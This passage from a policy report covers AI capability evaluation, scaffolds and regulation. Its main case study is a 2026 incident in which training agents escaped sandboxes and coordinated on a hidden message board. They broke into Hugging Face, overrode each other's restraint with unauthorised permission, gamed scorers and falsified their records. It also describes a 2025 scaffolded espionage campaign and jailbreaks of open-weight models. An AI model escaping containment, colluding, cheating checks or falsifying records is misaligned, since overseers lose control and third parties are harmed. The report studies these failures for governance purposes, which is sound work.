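A model that takes twice as many moves as the human therefore earns 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Models get a small bonus for beating the human baseline, but it cannot raise the total above 100 per cent. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason or run software for any length of time between moves without losing points.

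The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 hidden. It uses 55 of the hidden games, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and the other 55 for a competition. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the semi-private set, about 0.5 per cent.

### What the second scaffold does

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. The model can write notes that it will see later, and it has to decide for itself what to record.

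OpenAI had criticised this kind of set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its models reason privately before they act, and the scaffold discarded this reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every move. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part.

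OpenAI switched on two features it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning available for later moves, and compaction summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, up from 13.3, and produced about a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize's second scaffold, the Provider Adapter, gives Astra the same two features. Neither is specific to games, and OpenAI recommends both to developers who build on its models.

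ARC Prize nevertheless treats the Standard result as the comparable one, because every company's model is tested under the same conditions. It also believes a truly general intelligence should solve the games with this simple interface. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI published its July results, ARC Prize replied that it had left out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, and says the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the tools its developer designed for it.

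News coverage soon confused the two scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, scores that came from different scaffolds. TNW admits it made the same mistake. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness.

ARC Prize's choice makes sense for ranking models, although identical conditions can still disadvantage a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning. The higher score is more useful for judging risk, because an attacker would have no reason to switch off features that any paying developer can use.

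### Capability as a function of four things

We can write a system's capability at a given task as

C = f(M, I, S, A)

where M is the trained model, I the inference compute, S the scaffold and A any restricted assets, such as classified data. The three kinds of non-model gain that Goemans and colleagues distinguish are then changes in one term while the others stay fixed:

- Inference gain = f(M, I₂, S, A) − f(M, I₁, S, A)
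- Systems gain = f(M, I, S₂, A) − f(M, I, S₁, A)
- Asset gain = f(M, I, S, A₂) − f(M, I, S, A₁)

The gain from a better model is the change when only M differs.

In practice, the line between model and system is less clear. Goemans and colleagues count fine-tuning for a narrow purpose as a systems gain, although it changes the model's weights. Techniques also move from the scaffold into the model. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, step-by-step reasoning began as an external addition to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1.

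Astra's systems gain is 99.9 − 62.7 = 37.2 points. Claude Opus 5 held the record on the Standard harness in July with 30.2 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Compared with that score, the gain from a better model is 62.7 − 30.2 = 32.5 points, so on these figures the scaffold added slightly more than the new model did.

The comparison is rough because the runs also differ in reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Astra's 62.7 came at maximum effort and its 99.9 at high effort. ARC Prize had little time to test Opus 5 and ran it only at high effort. The choice of older model affects the comparison even more.

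| What changed | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: Opus 5 (high) to Astra (max), Standard | 30.2 | 62.7 | 32.5 |
| Model: Opus 5 (high) to Astra (high), Standard | 30.2 | 54.8 | 24.6 |
| Model: GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra (max), Standard | 7.8 | 62.7 | 54.9 |
| Scaffold: Astra, Standard (max) to Adapter (high) | 62.7 | 99.9 | 37.2 |
| Scaffold: Astra at max effort in both | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
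| Scaffold: Astra at high effort in both | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |

With effort set to high throughout, the scaffold raised the score nearly twice as much as switching from Opus 5 to Astra did, although the two companies' "high" settings may not use the same amount of computation. But compared with Sol, OpenAI's previous model, the new model added more than the scaffold. Both the model and the scaffold matter a great deal, but we can't tell from these figures which matters more.

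Scores are also capped at 100 per cent. Astra could gain at most 37.3 points over its Standard harness score, and it gained 37.2 with the Provider Adapter. It would have scored almost the same with a much better scaffold, so the test cannot show how much the adapter might add on harder problems.

The ceiling can also hide differences between models. To divide the total rise of 69.7 points between the model and the scaffold, we would need a score for Opus 5 on the same games with its own developer's context management. If that score were 90 per cent, switching to Astra would account for only 9.9 points of the rise, but if it were 40 per cent, the switch would account for 59.9.

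Extra computation does not explain the scaffold's effect. The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every effort level, and Astra used 49 per cent fewer tokens with it in the cases it solved with both scaffolds. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the Adapter, far more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

In the Standard harness, effort made a large difference. Astra scored 17.5 per cent at low effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum, although it scored 35.2 per cent with no reasoning effort. The maximum-effort run was the cheapest, at about $26,000 compared with almost $50,000 for "none", perhaps because a model that reasons before each move wastes fewer moves. The effort setting is therefore a poor measure of total inference compute. In the Adapter, effort hardly mattered, but the scores were too close to the highest possible score to vary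 much.

### Scaffolds built by outsiders

OpenAI knew about retained reasoning and compaction and could use them in its own tests before release. Scaffolds that others build after release are a bigger problem for pre-deployment evaluation, and people have built many for ARC-AGI-3.

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold in which the model writes a program that predicts what each move will do. The scaffold checks the program against every move so far, uses it to search for a good plan, and carries the plan out one move at a time. If the game does something the program did not predict, the scaffold stops and the model revises the program. On the 25 public games, four configurations of three frontier models scored 1.2 to 20.2 per cent with a basic scaffold, 45.4 to 62.3 per cent with the developers' own programming agents, and 86.1 to 99.2 per cent with Schema.

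The researchers also removed parts of Schema to see which ones helped. On the ten longest games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9 per cent with the complete scaffold, 52.4 per cent without the check after each move, and 58.8 per cent when it kept its theory of the game in prose instead of a program. These drops make it unlikely that the gain came only from more attempts or a lucky prompt.

Much simpler additions also help. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave a standard programming agent a file recording every move and its result, which the agent could search with code. GPT-5.5's average score on the public games rose from 24.0 to 41.2 per cent. The agent's instructions were only about 30 lines long, so a competent programmer could copy the idea in an afternoon.

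These results need caution because they come from the public games. ARC Prize made those games easier than the hidden ones, and anyone can study them while designing a scaffold. To demonstrate the problem, ARC Prize released a scaffold that scores 100 per cent on all of them by replaying human solutions. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* labels outside scores on public sets as self-reported.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares Opus 5's score using this open-source toolkit with the model's official score of 30.2 per cent. The toolkit was run on 25 games, the size of the public set, whereas the official score comes from the hidden games. The difference of almost 70 points therefore does not measure how much the toolkit helped, though it may well have helped a great deal.

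A scaffold can also do well on one game and fail on the next. ARC Prize asked researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the other games. One scaffold raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and left it at 0.0 on another.

The earlier benchmark ARC-AGI-2 provides a test on hidden problems. Its static puzzles require the solver to infer a rule from a few examples, and at least two non-experts solved every task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In December 2025 ARC Prize verified a score of 54 per cent for a system by the start-up Poetiq, which had Google's Gemini 3 Pro propose solutions, check them and try again. Gemini 3 Pro alone had scored 31 per cent. Poetiq's system cost about $31 per task, compared with $0.81 for the model alone, so the 23-point gain reflects both the system built around the model and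 a large increase in inference compute.

By July 2026 Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent on the same benchmark. Poetiq's scaffold had given its users early access to a level of ability that better models soon exceeded. Even a lead of a few months matters to a regulator, because users of such a scaffold have the ability before tests of the model alone would suggest that anyone does.

### Buying capability with computation

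The small Qwen3 model (4 billion parameters) that matched o3-mini, mentioned in the first section, shows how inference compute can partly replace training. The researchers used recursive self-aggregation, in which the model writes many solutions to a problem, then combines the best parts of several at a time into new ones, over several rounds. Goemans and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

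The method works best when someone can recognise a correct answer. Fox and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 five times on each ARC-AGI-3 game. The average score was 41.2 per cent, but the best attempt at each game averaged 60.1 per cent. A hacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked and ignore the failures, but someone who needs advice on an experiment may have no quick way to tell which of five answers is right.

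In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI measured how the token limit affects performance on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated cyberattack. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed steps by up to 59 per cent, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. An attacker would need a larger budget to do this but no extra skill.

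In the same study, with the limit fixed at 10 million tokens, about 18 months of model development raised the average by roughly eight steps, from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Raising the limit tenfold added about six more steps for Opus 4.6, bringing its average to about 16. No model in the study came close to finishing all 32 steps on average, so a ceiling distorts these figures less than it does Astra's.

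### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes how the Chinese state-sponsored group from the first section used its scaffold on real targets. Anthropic detected the operation in September 2025. The scaffold split an attack into small tasks and passed them to copies of Claude, which the group had tricked by presenting the tasks as legitimate security work. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded with a few.

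Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved a few important steps. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary, freely available security tools. Their advantage came from coordination, so this is an example of systems gain rather than asset gain.

We cannot measure that gain because nobody knows how the same group would have done using Claude without a scaffold. The account also comes only from Anthropic, which reports that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have passwords that did not work, so people still had to check the results. Even so, the case answers one doubt about the benchmark evidence by showing that a group outside a laboratory did bother to build such a system for harm.

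### How much the base model matters

The ARC-AGI-3 results support the objection, raised in the first section, that a scaffold helps only if the model inside it is already strong. In the PRO-LONG scaffold, with the same limit on moves, Opus 4.6 scored 42.4 per cent and the newer Claude Fable 5 scored 82.1. Fable's figure is inflated because it is the better of two attempts, but that probably doesn't account for a 40-point difference.

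*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes a more extreme case. Banwait adapted Prime Agent, a scaffold whose developers reported 95.5 per cent on the public games with the frontier model Opus 5, to work with a weaker open-weight model on a single graphics chip. It scored between 0.00 and 0.27 on the hidden competition games. In one set of ten games, the model restarted levels more than 350 times without completing any. The weaker model wasn't the only handicap, because the hidden games were also harder and the system had only nine hours for all of them.

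Banwait then built a scaffold to suit the weaker model. It uses ordinary code, with no training, to turn each screen into a list of objects and their positions. It labels measurements as facts and inferences, such as which object the player controls, as guesses, and it includes a quick way to test each guess. With this scaffold, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 16.53 on the hidden games. The competition's first milestone winner had scored 1.21.

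Banwait's result supports both sides. It is far below what frontier models now achieve, which suggests that the base model sets a limit. But it is more than 30 times the best score any frontier model had achieved on ARC Prize's official test in March. That ratio is only a rough guide, because the two scores come from different hidden sets and Banwait designed his system specifically for these games. The result still shows how much someone could do eight months later with one chip, a free model and a good scaffold.

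Goemans and colleagues argue that more people can reach a dangerous level of ability as cheaper models improve. Suppose an attack requires a capability of 50 on some scale. If the best open model scores 20 and a good scaffold adds 15, the total is 35, and nobody can carry out the attack with it. If the next open model scores 40, the same scaffold brings it to 55. The base model still limits what the scaffold can achieve, but anyone who can copy the scaffold now has the capability the attack requires.

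It is hard to tell when a smaller model has reached such a level, as a dispute about Claude Mythos Preview shows. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), the security company AISLE reported that small, cheap models could recognise flaws that Anthropic had presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries. All eight models it tested identified a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. AISLE concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model.

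AISLE weakened this test by first picking out the relevant piece of code. Mythos Preview had to find the flaws in large programs, where a model that raises too many false alarms is of little use. Recognising a flaw is also easier than writing an exploit for it, and the exploits worried Anthropic's testers most. AISLE sells a system for finding flaws, so it has an interest in the conclusion. A good scaffold could do some of the searching by giving a small model one piece of code after another, but the test did not measure how well that works.

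### The user

The formula leaves out the person who uses the system. This hardly matters in the ARC-AGI-3 tests, because the model plays alone, but it matters much more when someone has to carry out a model's advice by hand.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence, a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Over several weeks they attempted laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group. The models did well on written biology tests but did not make beginners noticeably better at the work as a whole.

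This is reassuring, but less so than it first seems, because the percentages correspond to only about four people in one group and five in the other. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 9 points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the models could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers combined the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

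The models are also old, because the trial took place in the summer of 2025, before Mythos Preview, Opus 5 or Astra existed. A newer model might explain a procedure better or catch a beginner's mistake sooner. But no model can give someone manual skill, and it may not detect that an experiment has gone wrong if the user doesn't notice or can't describe what happened.

The trial tested only novices. Trained biologists might gain much more from the same model, because they could carry out its suggestions and recognise the bad ones, or they might gain less, because they already know most of what it could tell them. In hacking, a scaffold can take over much of the user's work, as it did in the espionage campaign. Laboratory work still depends on the person doing it, so we can infer little about how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon from how much the system built around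 it improves its results in a cyber test.

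## The Hugging Face intrusion: harm before release

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data sets, during an internal test of their hacking skill. OpenAI had never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, whereas in the espionage campaign of 2025, people chose the targets and Claude did most of the work.

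### From the first message to disclosure

The two main accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is by two METR employees and one employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, and could remove non-public information from their report. Because there was so much text, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

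In May and June, OpenAI started reinforcement learning runs to train several new research models. The models' agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and in many tasks they were not allowed to use the internet or contact each other. On 12 May one agent nevertheless left a message for others on a shared internal service, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May, but the managers who dealt with the next incident did not understand its significance. When the agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July, the security team repaired it and, as a side effect, erased the messages.

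OpenAI then resumed its tests with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test environment failed again, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. On 11 July they entered Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, obtained a limited amount of private data and collected login details for the company's messaging platform. Agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data to a public page. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

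Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but it did not know whose agent it was. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then the agents had returned to OpenAI's own network, where they eventually gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI's monitoring alerted the company on 19 July, eight days after the break-in and 68 days after the first message. OpenAI linked the alert to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. It said the events had not affected its customers' data or its products.

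### Cheating on impossible tasks

ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which have no solution. These tasks make up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that some tried riskier methods as they reasoned for longer.

Within hours the agents found a way to work out the hidden data without solving the tasks. However, they had read about the benchmark online and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores. Wijk and colleagues, who had the transcripts, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Early news reports had described them as searching for answers in Hugging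 Face's data.

The attack therefore did not require a malicious user or any wish to harm Hugging Face. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

### Hundreds of agents working together

The Hugging Face intrusion contradicts two assumptions. Most of the instruments described so far rest on the first, that a model becomes dangerous when its developer releases it. Pre-deployment evaluations usually also rest on the second, that testers can learn what they need by running one copy at a time.

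OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which should have worked alone. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They divided up the work, and one agent became a coordinator that sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues chose 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so could have made them fail their own tasks. The group reached some goals that no agent could have reached alone.

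The group also weakened some agents' restraint. One agent recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused. Another agent then posted permission to continue, which it had no authority to give, and the first accepted it. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Large numbers also make rare behaviour likely. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 tries to set up a forbidden channel, and that the agents act independently. A tester who runs the model 100 times has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing this happen. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does it is

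1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 0.86

One agent started the main message board in July, and others joined when they noticed it. From then on the agents no longer acted independently, so OpenAI could predict even less of what would follow by testing agents in isolation. Goemans and colleagues had treated collective behaviour largely as a future problem.

### Similar incidents

Anthropic and Google have had incidents similar to OpenAI's. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar case on 18 September. A Gemini model had gained access to three real companies by finding information online and guessing login details, which it misjudged to be within the scope of its test. Google could probably prevent such a mistake by marking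 the test's limits more clearly, but this would not stop agents that correctly identify the limits and continue past them.

The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* mentions similar cases at Meta and at Moonshot, a Chinese developer, and describes an earlier one at OpenAI. In May, agents in training used RubyGems, a website that distributes software to programmers, to get internet access. The site's operator suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI said its agents had used the site only for harmless tasks and to gather public information.

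### Which rules applied

The American testing order of June 2026 could not have prevented the intrusion, because its procedure starts with a planned release and OpenAI planned none for the main model. A check before internal use, like the one Anthropic carried out on Claude Mythos Preview, would have come earlier, but still after the agents exchanged their first messages during training. OpenAI's own framework came closest, since it requires appropriate security while a model at the High level is in development, but it lets OpenAI judge what is appropriate.

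California's SB 53 covers internal use, but the state normally receives a developer's risk summaries only every three months, and in July the break-in came just three days after the first message on the new board. The law's duty to report incidents probably did not apply either, as explained earlier. California therefore sued OpenAI under older laws. A group of Republican state attorneys general is also examining the case, according to *OpenAI разкри нова атака на своя ИИ*, a Bulgarian article in 24 Chasa based on Politico's reporting.

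In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the intrusion showed a need for stronger duties to share information. The EU's reporting duty did have some effect. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public found out (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

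But OpenAI did not formally report the RubyGems incident. Independent security researchers disclosed it in September, and a Commission spokesperson then confirmed that the AI Office had received no report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as a message board.

The law may not have required these reports. According to DLA Piper (2025), the AI Act leaves many of the terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined. OpenAI could argue that a few days of disruption at RubyGems was not serious enough to qualify. Euractiv suggests that the company interprets the duty narrowly. This is a problem because the agents' use of RubyGems in May was an early sign of the behaviour that led to the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

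### Does the EU Act cover a model in testing?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of a model before someone places it on the market or puts it into service. If the exemption covers the July tests, the EU's duties on risk, security and incident reporting may not have applied to them.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which in the Act means temporary tests that a developer arranges outside the laboratory to gather data and check that a system complies with the rules. An accidental escape from a laboratory hardly fits that description, even if it leads to an attack on a real company, so this exclusion probably does not bring such an escape under the Act.

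In October 2026 the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic turned this into a practical dispute. Both companies had already voluntarily provided documents, which the office considered insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, quotes a Commission official who said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. But the official believes that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example.

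The lawyers who disagree argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, and that the exemption therefore puts testing outside its scope. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation". Its main duties depend on whether a company has supplied a product, and he sees no clear consensus on what the AI Office can do about a model still in testing. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes that the Commission has enough legal power and that the AI Office mainly needs more political support, money and expertise.

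The lawyers seem to have the better reading, because the exemption depends on whether the model has reached the market and contains no condition about the model's effects. The Commission can reply that it treats a model as one product throughout its life. In September it told Soares that a provider's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This argument is strongest for a model that a company eventually sells. It may apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, two days before the break-in. It is weaker for the research model, which OpenAI never intended to put on any market.

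The official's position would also make the Act much less useful for preventing harm. If the duties begin only when a model escapes and affects the EU market, the provider had no duty under the Act to prevent the escape, though the AI Office could demand a report and corrections afterwards. The power to withdraw a model from the market would also achieve little if the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a company can simply say it has shut down the model and is now using another.

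As signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The Commission could ask whether they kept these commitments, but a company that believed the Act did not apply might also challenge that inquiry. No court has decided whether such incidents are reportable under the Act. In an article for the website Lawfare, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

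### Proposed remedies and their costs

In September 2026 OpenAI said that large training runs would need a safety case before they could continue. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use under particular conditions. This requirement would move the main decision from release to training, where the trouble began in May. It would also delay development. OpenAI says that its security work after the intrusion, during which it also paused some training, took a lot of engineering effort and slowed its frontier research.

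A safety case is also limited by what its writers know. In early July OpenAI's security team could have argued in good faith that it had repaired the test environment, because it did not understand what the agents had been using the environment for. An outside reviewer might have asked better questions, but would have needed to know about the warning signs from May.

Containment standards would set minimum security for dangerous tests. OpenAI has begun to use more isolated sandboxes and stronger barriers between its test systems and the internet. Pandit suggested that regulators specify what they might require, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

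Strict isolation makes some tests less realistic. The sandboxes were connected to the shared service because agents needed to install software. Without such tools, a model may fail at tasks it could do in normal use, and testers would underestimate its abilities. OpenAI also ran the July tests with fewer safeguards than its products have, to measure what the models could do.

Monitoring requires less compromise because it can run outside the model without changing its tools. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Monitoring uses computing power, and false alarms will interrupt valuable work, but wrongly pausing a test usually does less harm than letting an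 attack continue for a week.

Testing many agents together would address the second assumption. A developer could run hundreds of copies with a shared channel and watch whether they cooperate on forbidden goals. This would be expensive to run and slow to analyse, as the investigation at OpenAI showed. It could also be dangerous, because a large group of capable agents that could communicate caused the harm in July. A cheaper test would put one agent in a sandbox, send it fake messages from other agents, and see whether it accepts their instructions. That could detect whether an agent will act on false permission from another agent, but not the abilities that hundreds of real agents gain by working together.

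With better reporting on internal use, regulators could learn about unreleased models and about incidents that fall short of a disaster. But a narrow reporting rule misses cases like RubyGems, and under a broad one regulators could overlook an important warning among hundreds of minor cases of agents breaking rules in a sandbox. Companies could report serious escapes at once and summarise the rest, although they would still have to recognise which ones were serious.

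METR has also proposed independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned repairs would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months and would require deep access to the company. The August investigation was voluntary, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about discouraging invitations.

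### Was it only a security failure?

A sceptic could say that the incident requires no new kind of governance. OpenAI put capable hacking agents in a badly sealed environment, ignored early warnings and did not watch the agents closely enough. On this view, the company needs better sandboxes and monitoring, as any company would after a break-in.

OpenAI's own findings give this view considerable support. Its chain-of-thought monitors, which already covered many of its training runs, were not running on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. In later experiments, ChatGPT's production scaffold and instructions reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026),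 the company's technical report also shows that it missed several signs that models were escaping from their test environments.

These figures come from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that it can fix the problem. OpenAI also knew what the agents had done when it improved its monitor, so the monitor may do less well against new behaviour. And a hundredfold reduction may not be enough at this scale. If one agent in 100 would attack infrastructure, 20,000 agents would include about 200 attackers, and about two would remain after the reduction.

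The security explanation also leaves out why the agents tried to get out. OpenAI found that complex cheating and forbidden communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training rewarded some of the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July. OpenAI believes the forbidden communication grew out of training that let agents work together. A stronger sandbox would contain these habits without removing them, and the agents found a new way out within days of the July repair.

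Some agents also learned to falsify parts of their own records because they expected the scorer to read them. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked. All were small, but monitoring depends on such records.

OpenAI is working on its models' behaviour as well as their containment. In training, it now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and it is developing exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. It is too early to know how well this works. In late September, after OpenAI had begun introducing its new controls, another agent got past a network filter during training.

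Ordinary engineering would therefore probably have stopped the July attack, but the evidence does not show that it will be enough for more capable models. Even if it is enough, it will only help if companies do it. OpenAI had a monitoring system before the attack and had seen warning signs in May, but it had no clear legal duty to extend the monitoring to its internal tests or to stop them while it investigated.

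## Open-weight models: when anyone can run and change the model

Once OpenAI knew what its agents had done to Hugging Face, it could stop them, because they ran on its own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Two of the leading open-weight models of 2026 come from Chinese companies. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Both can do much of what the best closed models could do a few months earlier, including hacking. This limits how much a company like Anthropic can achieve by keeping Claude Mythos Preview from the public.

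### What publication changes

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve its filters when someone gets round them, and withdraw the model. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, a developer that releases the weights loses these options permanently, because people can copy the files, pass them on and run them on private machines. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users with the weights can often undo that training easily.

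The refusals may also be inconsistent to begin with. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten agentic tasks that asked it to develop exploits without stating a malicious purpose. CAISI adds that people who run the model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks. A regulator should therefore pay more attention to what an open-weight model can do than to what it refuses to do.

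Few people own the kind of data-centre chips that CAISI rented to run GLM-5.2, so "anyone" needs some qualification, but renting is cheap. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance later, within a year or less, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

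### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually express the lag between closed and open models as the time it takes an open model to match a closed model's performance. Estimates for 2026 range from about three to eight months, partly because researchers measured different things.

AISI compared the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro, also open-weight, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On another test, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI concluded that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

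AISI puts less weight on the simulated attacks because it has only a few of them and cannot tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. *Import AI* (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, takes the larger gap as a sign that open models generalise less well than their scores suggest. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

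CAISI measured general ability and found a longer lag. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) put the model about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. CAISI treats models like students who sit the same exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI uses the results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

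DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. The difference comes mainly from the choice of tests. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and included two private ones. Private tests matter because developers can tune a model to a public one. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 79 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming benchmark. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 42 and 60 per cent. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking.

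Using its general index, which relies on public benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. This rule is generous to open models, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5 per cent of resampled results. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag rose to six months.

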